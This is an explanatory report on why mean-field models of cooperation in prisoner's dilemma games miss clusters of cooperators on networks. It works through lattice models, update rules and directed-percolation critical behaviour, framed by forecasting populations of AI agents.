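# Mean-field forecasts of cooperation among networked AI agents, and the clusters they leave out

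## What is a mean-field forecast of cooperation, and what does it leave out?

A mean-field forecast of cooperation predicts how many members of a population will cooperate from population averages alone, as if every member were equally likely to deal with every other. It leaves out the groups that cooperators can form when agents deal only with a few lasting neighbours. Those groups can keep cooperation going where the forecast predicts it will end. This known weakness now matters outside biology and economics because developers are setting up populations of AI agents (programs, mostly built on language models, that act with little supervision), and these agents often deal with a limited set of partners. Researchers have begun to forecast the behaviour of these populations with mean-field models. If those forecasts have the same weakness, measuring each agent more carefully won't correct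 it, because the error comes from how the model combines the agents.

### Two versions of the prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of a conflict between private and common interest. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

Much of the theory uses a simple version called the donation game. A cooperator gives up a payoff of c so that its partner gains b; a defector does neither. For example, an agent might spend effort worth c checking a partner's work, sparing the partner an error worth b. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal note in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* that this is a prisoner's dilemma whenever b > c > 0.

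Many simulation studies use the weak prisoner's dilemma, which has a single parameter, the temptation T. An agent gets 1 if both agents cooperate, T (greater than 1) if it defects against a cooperator, and 0 otherwise. The game is "weak" because an agent facing a defector gets 0 whatever it does. In *Social Network Reciprocity as a Phase Transition in Evolutionary Cooperation*, Floría, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2008) place it on the border between the prisoner's dilemma proper and the snowdrift game, where the best reply to a defector is to cooperate.

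| Own move and partner's move | Donation game | With b = 5, c = 1 | Weak prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | b − c | 4 | 1 |
| Cooperate against a defector | −c | −1 | 0 |
| Defect against a cooperator | b | 5 | T |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The notation in the original papers can mislead readers of this report. Floría and colleagues write b for the temptation, and so do Szabó and Fáth in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a long review of the field written for physicists. A b of 1.05 in those works is a T of 1.05 here, not a benefit. Rescaling the payoffs also does not turn the donation game into the weak game. Dividing the donation payoffs in the table by 4, so that mutual cooperation yields 1, gives a temptation of 1.25, but it also leaves a loss of 0.25 for cooperating with a defector, and the weak game has no such loss.

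### The forecast for a well-mixed population

Let x be the share of cooperators. In a well-mixed population, every agent is equally likely to interact with every other, so each agent meets a cooperator with probability x. In the donation game, a cooperator then earns bx − c per game on average, and a defector earns bx.

The replicator equation, the standard equation of evolutionary game theory, turns these payoffs into change over time. It makes each strategy's share grow in proportion to the gap between that strategy's payoff and the population's average payoff. With only two strategies this comes to

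dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (cooperators' payoff − defectors' payoff).

The difference in the bracket is (bx − c) − bx = −c, which leaves

dx/dt = −c x(1 − x).

The benefit cancels out because cooperators and defectors receive cooperators' gifts at the same rate. Their payoffs differ only by the cost of cooperating. The right-hand side is therefore negative for any x between 0 and 1, so cooperation declines to zero.

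Cimini (2014), in *Evolutionary network games*, solved an equation of the same form for a different game, one in which a single contributor is enough to serve everyone next to it. Carried over to the donation game, the solution from a starting share x₀ is

x(t) = 1 / (1 + (1/x₀ − 1)e^(ct)).

With b = 5 and c = 1, a population that starts with half its members cooperating has fewer than 1 per cent cooperators by time 5. One that starts at 99 per cent falls to half at about time 4.6, and at time 10 fewer than one agent in 200 still cooperates. As cooperation declines, its average earnings fall from almost 4 per game to almost nothing. Raising b to 500 would not change any of these times.

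Cooperation also dies out in the weak prisoner's dilemma, but more slowly. Cooperators earn x and defectors earn Tx, so dx/dt = −(T − 1)x²(1 − x). The extra factor of x slows the decline as cooperators become rare.

Whether a mean-field forecast of cooperation is zero depends on the update rule, the rule by which agents change strategy. Szabó and Fáth consider agents that compare their payoff with another agent's and copy that agent's strategy with a probability that depends on the difference. Cooperation again dies out, for any number of partners and any amount of noise in the copying. If each agent instead picks the action that gives it the higher payoff, with some errors, the review's formula gives a final share of cooperators of 1/(1 + e^(zc/K)) in the donation game, where z is the number of games an agent plays and K is the strength of the noise. That share is close to zero when errors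 are rare and approaches one half when choices are nearly random. It also does not depend on b.

### From neighbours to averages

An agent's payoff depends on what its own neighbours do, but these calculations replace each neighbour's chance of cooperating with x, the average for the whole population. This step is easy to overlook because it holds in a large well-mixed population. Cimini explicitly assumes that, for any pair of agents, a neighbour cooperates with a probability equal to the population's share of cooperators. Floría and colleagues apply the same step to a random network and state that it neglects local fluctuations in that share.

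According to Szabó and Fáth, the step is exact for large populations if every agent is linked to every other, or if each agent has only a few partners but redraws them at random at every time step, so that no pair has a shared past.

The average level of cooperation in a population can be far from the level among an agent's neighbours. In a ring of ten agents, each plays the donation game with its left and right neighbours. Agents 1 to 5 cooperate and agents 6 to 10 defect, so the fraction of cooperators, x, is one half. Agents 2, 3 and 4 have only cooperating neighbours, while agents 1 and 5 have one cooperator and one defector each, so the average share of cooperating neighbours among the five cooperators is 4/5. Agents 6 and 10 have one cooperating neighbour each and the other three defectors have none, so the average among defectors is 1/5. The mean-field approximation would use one half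 for both groups.

The gap between the two averages, 4/5 − 1/5 = 3/5, is the assortment of this arrangement: the average share of cooperators among cooperators' neighbours, minus that among defectors' neighbours. The measure goes back to Bergstrom, in *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation*. Sobkowicz (2003), in *Comments on Evolution of Cooperation*, restates it and gives the result that matters here. If a is the assortment, cooperators out-earn defectors in the donation game by

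ab − c.

When a = 0, this reduces to the well-mixed value, −c. When a is positive, the benefit also matters, because cooperators receive more of it than defectors do. On the ring, with b = 5 and c = 1, cooperators average 3 per game and defectors 1, a lead of 2, which matches the formula. The mean-field calculation for the same ten agents gives cooperators 1.5 and defectors 2.5, which wrongly puts defectors ahead by 1.

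If the same five cooperators occupy every second place, each has only defectors as neighbors. The assortment is then −1, and cooperators trail defectors by 6. Half the agents cooperate in both rings, so a theory that tracks only the population average must give the same forecast for both.

A lead in average payoff does not guarantee that cooperation will spread. Agents on the ring copy only their neighbours, so strategies can change only at the two borders of the group. There a cooperator averages 1.5 per game and the defector next to it 2.5. If agents copy a randomly chosen neighbour that earns more, the group shrinks from its edges even though cooperators earn more on average. If agents copy their highest-earning neighbour, the border cooperator keeps cooperating, because its neighbour inside the group earns 4 per game. The condition ab > c does determine whether cooperation spreads when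 competition is population-wide. *Mobility can promote the evolution of cooperation via emergent self-assortment dynamics* describes a model in which agents interact in groups but compete with the whole population to reproduce, and cooperators increase exactly when assortment times benefit exceeds cost. On a network, as Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Hauert point out in *Positive and negative selective assortment*, assortment in one neighbourhood can be far from the average, so a single value of a leaves out these local differences.

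Placing five cooperators at random on the ring of ten agents does not, on average, produce positive assortment. A cooperator's neighbour is one of nine other agents, four of whom cooperate, while a defector's is one of nine, five of whom cooperate. The average assortment is therefore −1/9, and it approaches zero as the population grows. Positive assortment can develop later if agents copy their neighbours and keep playing with them, because this places similar agents next to each other. Izquierdo and colleagues list this combination of local imitation and local interaction among the usual causes of positive assortment.

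Cooperation can survive on a network when cooperators interact mostly with other cooperators, an effect called network reciprocity. *Evolutionary games on networks with negative edge-based environmental feedback* (Betz, Fu and Masuda, 2026) describes the mechanism as clusters that protect cooperators from exploitation by defectors. Whether the protection holds depends on the game, the update rule and the network.

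### Networks and clusters

Most of the evidence comes from a few standard kinds of network. The number of neighbours an agent has is its degree, k.

A lattice is a regular grid. On a square lattice, each agent usually has four neighbours, or eight if diagonals count. Neighbours are close together in space, and links form short loops throughout the grid.

In a random regular graph every agent also has the same degree, but the links are otherwise random. Short loops become vanishingly rare as the graph grows, so the links around any one agent look like a branching tree. This makes the graph useful to compare with the lattice. Segovia-Martin (2026), in *Topological Traps in Evolutionary Games*, for instance, ran the weak prisoner's dilemma on a 100 × 100 lattice with eight neighbours per agent and on a random regular graph with the same 10,000 agents and the same degree. Because size, degree,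 payoffs and update rule are the same, a difference in cooperation has to come from the pattern of the links.

In scale-free networks, agents have unequal degrees. The share of agents with degree k falls off as a power of k, typically with an exponent between 2 and 3. At an exponent of 3, agents with twice the degree are one-eighth as common. This decline is slow enough that some agents, called hubs, have very high degree. A well-known way to build such a network is to add agents one at a time, with each newcomer more likely to link to agents that already have many links.

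A cluster of cooperators is a connected group of cooperating agents. Segovia-Martin finds these clusters by deleting all defectors from the network and listing the connected pieces that remain. The clusters change from one round to the next as agents change strategy. The clustering coefficient, despite its similar name, is a property of the network alone. It is the share of an agent's pairs of neighbours that are linked to each other, usually averaged over all agents, and it does not depend on which agents cooperate.

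A cluster of cooperators and a positive clustering coefficient can each occur without the other. On the ring of ten, an agent's two neighbours have no link to each other, so the clustering coefficient is zero, even though half the ring was one cluster of cooperators. The coefficient is also zero on the square lattice with four neighbours per agent. If diagonals count as links, each agent has eight neighbours, and 12 of the 28 possible pairs among them are linked, which raises the coefficient to 3/7.

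### Fixed and reshuffled networks

Moving agents from a well-mixed population onto a network makes three changes at once. Each agent has few partners, some agents may have many more partners than others, and each agent keeps the same partners. Only the third change lets correlations between neighbours build up, but comparing a network with a well-mixed population can't separate its effect from those of the other two.

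Having few partners is enough to make neighbourhoods differ from the population average. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) point out in *Evolutionary game theory* that a small enough sample of a population may not resemble it. If four neighbours are drawn at random from a population that is half cooperators, the chance of getting exactly two cooperators is only 3/8. But these deviations affect cooperators and defectors alike, and in a donation game with random partners they cancel out of the average payoffs. Differences between the two groups can last only if agents keep the same neighbours.

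The cleaner comparison is between a fixed network and a reshuffled one, which keeps each agent's degree but redraws its partners, ideally in every round. Physicists call the two quenched and annealed. Both have the same hubs, number of games per agent, payoffs and update rule, so if cooperation survives on the fixed network and collapses on the reshuffled one, persistent neighbours sustained it. Szabó and Fáth also describe intermediate cases, lattices on which random partners replace a portion of each agent's neighbours in every round. As that portion rises, the system can shift from spatial to mean-field behaviour.

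The comparison can also show little difference. *Cooperation in the snowdrift game on directed small-world networks* (2010) reports similar behaviour on quenched and annealed networks in simulations of a snowdrift game with one-way links. Roca and colleagues found that lattices and random networks made little difference to cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas under one common copying rule, although the same networks clearly raised it in the stag hunt, a game in which the best choice is to match one's partner. A mean-field forecast always leaves out the correlations between neighbours, but sometimes they have little effect on cooperation.

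Theories of cooperation on networks differ in how much of the network's structure they keep. Well-mixed theory tracks only the share of cooperators in the whole population. Degree-based theory, which Cimini calls heterogeneous mean field, tracks a separate share for the agents of each degree. This accounts for hubs but still treats neighbours' choices as independent. Pair approximation tracks how many links join two cooperators, two defectors or one of each, which preserves the correlation between direct neighbours. Betz and colleagues found that it generally matched simulations on sparse networks more closely than mean-field theory did.

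## How do clusters of cooperators survive next to defectors?

When agents copy whoever earns the most around them, clusters of cooperators on a lattice can survive for the same reason as the group on the ring of ten. Each cooperator on the edge of a cluster has a neighbour further in that earns more than any defector nearby. The theoretical biologists Martin Nowak and Robert May demonstrated this effect in 1992 with a model simple enough to work through by hand, and much of the later work on network reciprocity starts from that model.

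### Nowak and May's model

Agents sit on a square lattice and play the weak prisoner's dilemma. In each round, every agent plays its eight neighbours and itself, and adds up the payoffs. All agents then update simultaneously, each adopting the strategy of the highest scorer among itself and its eight neighbours. The rules involve no chance or memory, so the starting arrangement and the temptation T determine all later rounds.

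A defector scores T for each neighboring cooperator and nothing else. A cooperator scores 1 for each neighboring cooperator, plus 1 for the game against itself.

In a lattice of defectors, each cooperator in a 2×2 block plays the other three and itself, so it scores 4. Twelve defectors surround the block. The eight along its sides each touch two cooperators and score 2T, and the four at its corners each touch one and score T. All twelve touch a cooperator that scores 4, so if 2T < 4, which means T < 2, they all switch to cooperation and the block becomes 4×4.

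When a 2×2 block of defectors sits in a lattice of cooperators, each defector touches five cooperators and scores 5T. The twelve cooperators around the block score only 7 or 8 because they touch defectors, but each also touches a cooperator that has no defector next to it and scores the full 9. They therefore switch to defecting only if 5T > 9, or T > 1.8.

When T is between 1.8 and 2, blocks of cooperators and blocks of defectors both grow. Where they meet, the outcome depends on the shape of the border. A large square of defectors gains ground at its corners, where a defector touches five cooperators and scores more than 9. It loses ground along its sides, where a defector touches only three cooperators and scores 3T, less than the 6 of the cooperator facing it. *Spatial Games* (Nowak, 2006) attributes the model's constantly changing patterns to this combination, with clusters of cooperators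 expanding, colliding, breaking up and forming again.

The share of cooperators hardly changes over time. *Mean-field interactions in evolutionary spatial games* (2021) puts the share at about 12 ln 2 − 8, or 0.318. A textbook chapter, *Part III. Spatial interactions on a grid*, reports the same figure at T = 1.85 for most starting arrangements. The replicator equation for a well-mixed population predicts no cooperators at any T above 1.

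The mean-field forecast is further off when T is below 1.8 than when it is above. *Dynamic fractals in spatial evolutionary games* (2017) averaged the results of 25 random starts at each value of T and found that the long-run share of cooperators fell from 0.7–0.9 to about 0.3 as T passed 1.8.

Playing against oneself is an odd feature of the model, and it helps cooperators, since it gives each of them a free point and gives defectors nothing. Many later studies drop it. The same arithmetic then yields lower thresholds, which Szabó and Fáth and Nowak also report:

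| Event | With self-play | Without self-play |
|---|---|---|
| A 2×2 block of cooperators grows | T < 2 | T < 3/2 |
| Blocks of defectors keep growing at their corners | T > 9/5 | T > 8/5 |
| Cooperators advance along a straight border | T < 2 | T < 5/3 |
| A 3×3 or larger rectangle of cooperators holds its ground | T < 3 | T < 8/3 |

Cooperators can survive without the point they earn from playing themselves, but over a narrower range of T. Without self-play, the range in which both cooperators and defectors can grow shrinks from a width of 0.2 to about 0.07, and the share of cooperators there is close to 0.30. A threshold of 2 in one paper and 5/3 in another may therefore mark the same transition, with and without self-play.

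### Which shapes hold out

With self-play, a lone cooperator scores 1 and each of the eight defectors around it scores T, which is more, so the cooperator switches to defection in the next round.

A 3×3 block is the smallest square with an agent that touches only cooperators. With self-play, its centre scores 9, its sides 6 and its corners 4. The highest-scoring defectors outside touch three cooperators and score 3T, which is 7.5 at T = 2.5. That is more than any cooperator on the edge of the block scores, but all eight edge agents also touch the centre, which scores more, so they keep cooperating. The defectors don't touch the centre, and the cooperators they do touch score at most 6, so they keep defecting and the block stays the same size.

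A strip two agents wide has no such interior, however long it is. Its members score at most 6, and it disappears at T = 2.5.

Defectors can still invade a cluster that has an interior if its border has an inner corner, as an L-shaped cluster's does. A defector in that corner touches five cooperators and scores 5T, which beats even an interior cooperator once T passes 1.8, or 1.6 without self-play. Rectangles have no inner corners, which is why the clusters left on the lattice at high temptation are rectangles at least three agents wide.

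When a defector's neighbours copy it, it has fewer cooperators to exploit. Without self-play, a lone defector among cooperators scores 8T, more than anyone near it, and all eight neighbours copy it. The nine defectors now mostly face each other, so the one in the centre scores 0, those on the sides 3T and those at the corners 5T. Nowak shows that for T below 6/5 the surrounding cooperators win back all but the centre, and the cycle repeats without defection spreading any further.

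Nowak describes a group of ten cooperators that travels across a lattice of defectors when T is between 3/2 and 5/3, again without self-play. One such group has little effect on its own, but when two collide they can set off a rapid expansion of cooperation.

According to Szabó and Fáth, the final share of cooperators also depends on the initial share, except in the range where both cooperators and defectors grow. This is because a random arrangement with few cooperators is much less likely to contain a compact group of them.

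### The dispute over simultaneous updating

All of this assumes that every agent switches at the same moment. In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), Huberman and Glance objected that agents in social systems seldom all act at once. They reran the model on a 99 × 99 lattice of cooperators with one defector at the centre. With simultaneous updating, they got Nowak and May's symmetrical pattern, which still had many cooperators after 217 generations. When at most one agent switched at a time, every agent was defecting within about a hundred generations. They report the same outcome for any starting arrangement with at least one defector.

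Szabó and Fáth explain the difference by the shape of the border: cooperators gain most along straight fronts, and one-at-a-time updating makes the fronts ragged. For example, at T = 1.85 with self-play, a defector on a straight front scores 5.55 and faces cooperators that score 6, so it switches when its turn comes. As a cooperator sticking out from the line, it scores only 4. The defectors on either side of it now touch four cooperators instead of three and score 7.4, while the best cooperator within its reach scores 7, so it switches back at its next turn. When the whole row switches together, the new cooperators have no defectors on either side to exploit them.

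Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994. According to *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates* (Saif and Gade, 2009), the three simulated the whole range of payoffs and found that cooperation also survives one-at-a-time updating for some values of T. The two kinds of updating led to different outcomes for T between 1.8 and 2. Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May also argued that simultaneous updating suits many organisms, which interact in one phase and reproduce in the next.

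Both sides were right about the cases they simulated. The shifting patterns that Huberman and Glance tried to reproduce occur only when the payoff for defecting against a cooperator is between 1.8 and 2, the range where it matters whether agents update simultaneously or one at a time. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, compared the two kinds of updating across many games and several copying rules. For agents that copy their best neighbour, they found mostly similar results, with differences concentrated in one region of payoffs, and they note that Huberman and Glance's game lies in that region. *On Long-Term Species Coexistence in Five-Species Evolutionary Spatial Cyclic Games* (2024) still describes the patterns as simple artefacts of simultaneous updating. That is fair for the patterns, but too strong if it means that clusters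 in general need simultaneous updating.

Nowak started from a single 3×3 cluster of cooperators at T = 1.59, without self-play, and let one random agent update at a time. The cluster grew into the surrounding defectors. A ragged front seems to be fatal to cooperators only when defectors can also gain at corners, which they can't at this value of T. A defector at a corner earns 5T = 7.95, slightly less than the 8 that an interior cooperator earns.

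Yang, Rong and Wang (2014), in *Cooperation percolation in spatial prisoner's dilemma game*, studied when a single cluster of cooperators comes to span a lattice. Each agent had four neighbours, and agents updated one at a time by copying the best performer in their neighbourhood. For T between 1 and 4/3, a spanning cluster required more than 75.5 per cent cooperators at the start. For T between 3/2 and 2, it required more than 95.5 per cent. For T between 4/3 and 3/2, one initial defector was enough to prevent a spanning cluster, but many small clusters of cooperators survived in the gaps of a network of defectors.

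Saif and Gade tested how close to simultaneous updating must be for cooperation to survive in the disputed range. They let each agent update with a fixed probability in every round, at T = 1.83 with self-play and 70 per cent cooperators at the start. On a 60 × 60 lattice, cooperation eventually died out at a probability of 0.8925 but persisted at 0.905, so about nine in ten agents had to update together. Programs that act whenever a message arrives would fall well short of that, so the one-at-a-time results are the better guide to them. Delays may matter too. Huberman and Glance found that when agents acted on out-of-date scores, longer delays led to more cooperation, even without a common clock.

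### What survives at high temptation

Segovia-Martin counted which clusters remain as the temptation T rises, on the lattice and the random regular graph, both of degree eight. Agents simultaneously copied their best-scoring neighbour and did not play against themselves. Each run started with about half the agents cooperating and lasted 100 rounds. The averages below are over 1,000 runs for each network and value of T.

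| T | Share cooperating, lattice | Share cooperating, random regular graph |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.937 | 0.917 |
| 1.45 | 0.880 | 0.190 |
| 1.55 | 0.883 | 0.003 |
| 1.65 | 0.209 | 0.003 |
| 1.70 | 0.0002 | 0.004 |
| 1.80 | 0.00005 | 0.004 |
| 2.00 | 0.000008 | 0.0003 |

At T = 1.55, a mean-field forecast of zero cooperation is almost right for the random graph but badly wrong for the lattice, although agents on both have eight lasting neighbours. Knowing that agents have few, lasting partners is therefore not enough to predict the size of the forecast's error. The figure of 0.209 at T = 1.65 may be too low for the long run, because Nowak's simulations settle near 0.30 in that range and Segovia-Martin's runs ended with about 65 clusters each, many of them still growing.

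When T was above 5/3, every surviving cluster on the lattice was a full rectangle of at least 3×3. At T = 1.70, 77 per cent of them were 3×3 and 19 per cent were 3×4. Surviving clusters were also rare, with about one for every four or five runs at T = 1.70, one for every twenty at T = 1.80, and fewer than one for every hundred at T = 2.

The random graph has no blocks, because it has almost no short loops. Most of the surviving clusters there were stars. In the most common kind, one cooperator, the hub, has eight cooperating neighbours, none of which has any other cooperating neighbour. Every agent in the graph has the same degree, so the hub differs only in how many of its neighbours cooperate. The hub scores 8 and each outer member scores 1. A defector next to an outer member scores T if it touches no other cooperator. The defector outscores that member, but the member also touches the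 hub and copies the hub instead, so the star would last up to T = 8. A rectangle on the lattice gives way at T = 8/3, because a defector beside it can touch three of its members.

The second most common surviving cluster was a double star, in which two neighbouring hubs share fourteen outer members. At T = 1.80, 76 per cent of surviving clusters were single stars and 14 per cent were double stars, and an average run ended with almost three surviving clusters. These clusters are why the random graph has more cooperation left than the lattice at T = 1.80, even though it loses most of its cooperation at a much lower temptation.

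Rectangles and stars remain stable throughout the range Segovia-Martin tested, but they become rarer because fewer of them form. In an incomplete star, for example, a hub with three cooperating neighbours scores 3. A defector that touches only the hub scores T and joins the star, but if it also touches a stray cooperator elsewhere, it scores 2T and no longer joins from T = 1.5. On the lattice, a defector that touches three members of a 3×3 block and two strays scores 5T. At T = 1.7 that is 8.5, enough to outscore the centre of the block. A random start leaves many stray cooperators in the first few rounds. Each soon switches, but by then it may have given a neighbouring defector the points it needed to break up a cluster.

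## What is the phase transition, and why does mean-field theory miss it?

The rectangles and stars that survive at high temptation last only because the agents around them never copy a neighbour that earns less. If agents sometimes make that mistake, any cluster of cooperators can lose members and disappear. Cooperation then lasts only if clusters grow and split often enough to replace the ones that vanish. As the temptation T rises, clusters grow more slowly, and above some value of T they no longer replace those losses. Physicists call this value a critical point. In a large population, the long-run outcome changes there from some cooperation to none, which is called a phase transition.

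Mean-field theory predicts zero cooperation in the weak prisoner's dilemma at every T above 1, so its forecast does not change at the critical point.

### Szabó and Tőke's measurement

Szabó and Tőke (1998), in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, located the critical point on lattices of between 200 × 200 and 1,000 × 1,000 agents. Each agent plays the weak prisoner's dilemma with its four nearest neighbours and with itself, and adds up the payoffs. Agents update one at a time. A randomly chosen agent X, with total payoff E_X, picks a random neighbour Y, with total payoff E_Y, and copies Y's strategy with probability

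W = 1 / (1 + e^(−(E_Y − E_X)/K)).

This is the Fermi rule, named after a physics formula of the same form. K is the strength of the noise. At K = 0.1, an agent has a 99.3 per cent chance of copying a neighbour that earns 0.5 more, a 50 per cent chance of copying one that earns the same, and a 0.7 per cent chance of copying one that earns 0.5 less. At K = 0.5, the first chance falls to 73 per cent and the last rises to 27 per cent.

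The long-run outcome passes through three regimes as temptation (T) rises. At K = 0.5, every agent ends up cooperating if T is below 1.2687, cooperators and defectors coexist if T is between 1.2687 and 1.6644, and every agent defects if T is above 1.6644.

Defectors can die out even when T is greater than 1 because, as in Nowak and May's model, a lone defector loses its advantage once a neighbour copies it. In this model, the two defectors earn 3T each, while an adjacent cooperator earns 4, so if T is below 4/3, one of the two soon switches back. Small groups of defectors move around the lattice in this way, merging when they meet and sometimes vanishing.

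Near the upper boundary the roles are reversed. Small colonies of cooperators drift through a lattice of defectors, changing shape, splitting, merging and disappearing. At K = 0.1, the last of them vanish at T = 1.8472, with an uncertainty of 0.0001. Just below that value, the share of cooperators follows

share of cooperators ∝ (1.8472 − T)^β, with β = 0.56 ± 0.03.

The power β is a critical exponent. If it were 1, the share would fall to zero along a straight line. Because it is less than 1, the curve steepens as T approaches the critical point, and the share's sensitivity to T grows without limit, although the share still reaches zero continuously. *Evolutionary game theory* reports that cooperators disappear discontinuously under a different update rule, in which agents always copy their best-scoring neighbour.

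### How much of the effect comes from self-play

The critical point of 1.85 overstates how robust clusters are, because this model includes self-play. With self-play, two adjacent cooperators surrounded by defectors earn 2 each. A defector next to the pair is connected to only one of them and earns T, so the pair tends to grow whenever T is below 2. Without self-play, each cooperator earns 1, which is less than the defector earns, so the pair tends to shrink.

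Amaral and de Oliveira (2021), in *Criticality and Griffiths phases in random games with quenched disorder*, used the same lattice, rule and noise but left out self-play, and found the critical point at 1.0356. Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki, in *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*, found that the critical temptation is highest at a noise level of about K = 0.32 and falls towards 1 when noise is very weak or very strong. Even at a favourable noise level, clusters on this lattice survive only up to a temptation about 7 per cent above the reward for mutual cooperation.

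Small changes in how agents choose whom to copy can make that margin much larger. In *Promotion of cooperation induced by nonlinear attractive effect in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, Guan, Wu and colleagues kept the Fermi rule but made agents more likely to compare themselves with high-earning neighbours.

| Square lattice, four neighbours | Noise K | Temptation at which cooperators die out | Source |
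|---|---|---|---|
| With self-play | 0.1 | 1.8472 | Szabó and Tőke |
| With self-play | 0.5 | 1.6644 | Szabó and Tőke |
| Without self-play | 0.1 | 1.0356 | Amaral and de Oliveira |
| Without self-play | 0.4 | 1.0728 | Szabó and Fáth |
| Without self-play, simultaneous updating | 0.1 | 1.022 | Guan and colleagues |
| The same, neighbour chosen in proportion to its payoff | 0.1 | 1.284 | Guan and colleagues |
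| The same, highest-earning neighbour always chosen | 0.1 | 1.995 | Guan and colleagues |

The pattern of links can have a similar effect. On the kagome lattice, agents also have four neighbours, but the links form triangles that meet at their corners. Szabó and colleagues found that the critical temptation on this lattice rises to 3/2 as noise approaches zero.

Self-play also changes the mean-field forecast, so it is wrong to compare the lattice's critical point of T = 1.8472 with a forecast threshold of 1. Suppose agents in a well-mixed population play four random partners and themselves. Cooperators then average 4x + 1 and defectors 4Tx, where x is the share of cooperators. Cooperators earn more than defectors when they are rare, and the two payoffs are equal at x = 1/(4(T − 1)). For T above 1.25, this gives a lasting mixture of cooperators and defectors. The forecast is 62.5 per cent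 cooperators at T = 1.4, where Szabó and Tőke's lattice had 51.5 per cent, and 29.5 per cent at T = 1.8472, where the lattice has none. Near the critical point, the forecast is therefore too high with self-play and too low without it.

### Directed percolation

Once every agent defects, there is no cooperator left to copy, and cooperation cannot return. Full defection is therefore an absorbing state, one that a population can enter but never leave. Szabó and Fáth compare the decline of cooperation with the contact process, a simple epidemic model in which infected sites on a lattice infect their neighbours and recover at a fixed rate. Cooperators correspond to infected sites because a new one can appear only next to an existing one, and the process ends when the last one is gone.

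The contact process belongs to directed percolation, a large family of models that share the same critical exponents even though their rules differ. The name comes from liquid seeping through a porous material in only one direction. In these models, time takes the place of that direction. On a two-dimensional lattice, the exponent for the share of active sites is about 0.58, which is consistent with Szabó and Tőke's 0.56 ± 0.03.

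Later work has tested other exponents, so the evidence doesn't rest on a single match. When Amaral and de Oliveira started a lattice with 99 per cent cooperators, the share of cooperators settled at a positive level below the critical point and fell exponentially above it. At the critical point it fell as a power of time, t^(−0.46), where directed percolation gives t^(−0.45). Villegas and Meloni (2026), in *Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas*, ran the most precise test, on triangular lattices of up to 4,096 × 4,096 agents. They held T at 1.1 and varied the payoff for cooperating with a defector. When they started from a single cooperator at the critical point, the chance that any cooperators survived fell as t^(−0.44). The mean-field version of directed percolation gives 1/t. If t grows a hundredfold, the chance of survival falls by a factor of about 8 on the lattice and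 100 in the mean-field version. A mean-field theory that contains a critical point can therefore still be badly wrong about how long cooperation lasts there.

Games in this family can have different critical points. Villegas and Meloni found the same exponents in a two-player game and a three-player game, but to survive, cooperators needed a payoff from a defector of 0.038 in the first and 0.262 in the second. Mean-field theory predicts a threshold of zero for both, so the lattice made it harder for cooperators to survive in these two games.

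The exponents describe how a large population behaves as it nears the critical point. The table uses Szabó and Fáth's values for two dimensions.

| Quantity | Exponent | Change when T moves ten times closer to the critical point |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cooperators | 0.583 | Falls by 74 per cent |
| Size of fluctuations (population size × variance of the share) | −0.35 | Grows 2.2 times |
| Correlation length, the distance over which agents' strategies are related | −0.733 | Grows 5.4 times |
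| Relaxation time, how long the population takes to settle | −1.295 | Grows 20 times |

The last three quantities diverge, meaning that in an infinite population they would grow without limit. This is why mean-field theory is least accurate near the critical point. It assumes that neighbours' strategies are unrelated, but near that point even distant agents' strategies are correlated. Theories that track pairs or small blocks of agents have the same problem, since the correlations eventually extend beyond any block of fixed size.

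All of this assumes that agents are alike. Amaral and de Oliveira also gave each agent its own permanent payoffs, shifted at random by up to 0.3 from the standard ones. The critical temptation rose from 1.036 to about 1.19. Above it, cooperation declined as a power of time over a range of temptations. With identical agents, the decline would have been exponential and therefore faster. Physicists call such a range a Griffiths phase and attribute it to patches of the lattice where local conditions favour survival. Cooperation that will eventually disappear can therefore look stable for a long time in a mixed population.

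### Survival does not require one connected cluster

Ordinary percolation, by contrast, concerns whether a connected cluster spans the lattice at a given moment. Yang and colleagues located their thresholds of 75.5 and 95.5 per cent initial cooperators by comparing lattices from 100 × 100 to 1,600 × 1,600 agents. Each threshold is the starting share of cooperators at which a statistic of the largest cluster's size had the same value on all the lattices.

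The absence of a spanning cluster is weak evidence about whether cooperation survives. At the lower of the two thresholds, more than half the agents already cooperate in the long run.

Yang and colleagues also concluded that the two thresholds belong to different families of transition, because the exponents measured at each were close to the known values for its family. But *Percolation in spatial evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices* (2015) found ordinary random percolation throughout, and the review *Percolation on complex networks* (2021) adopts that result, so a close match between exponents can evidently mislead. The case for directed percolation is stronger because several groups have found it using different exponents, rules and lattices.

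### A transition without extinction

A population can also have a critical point when cooperation never dies out. To study this case, Floría and colleagues built a network in which 4,000 agents form a random regular graph of degree 4. Each of these agents is also linked to two hubs, one that always defects and one that always cooperates. Neither hub ever changes, because no agent that could convert it earns more than it does. The cooperating hub gets a secure income from a separate group of permanent cooperators, its supporters.

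The 4,000 agents play the weak prisoner's dilemma and update simultaneously. Each picks one of its six neighbours at random and, if that neighbour earned more, copies it with a probability proportional to the difference in earnings. When there are few supporters relative to the 4,000 agents, the fluctuations of cooperation in the simulations peak sharply at a critical temptation. The mean-field calculation gives smooth curves for both the level of cooperation and its fluctuations.

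The mean-field level stays above zero because of the cooperating hub. Any defector picks the hub one time in six, and the hub's supporters give it some payoff even if all 4,000 agents defect. New cooperators therefore keep appearing, so universal defection is not an absorbing state. Solving Floría and colleagues' equation for a very small group of supporters gives 50 per cent cooperation at T = 1, 21 per cent at T = 1.5 and 7 per cent at T = 2, with no sudden change in between.

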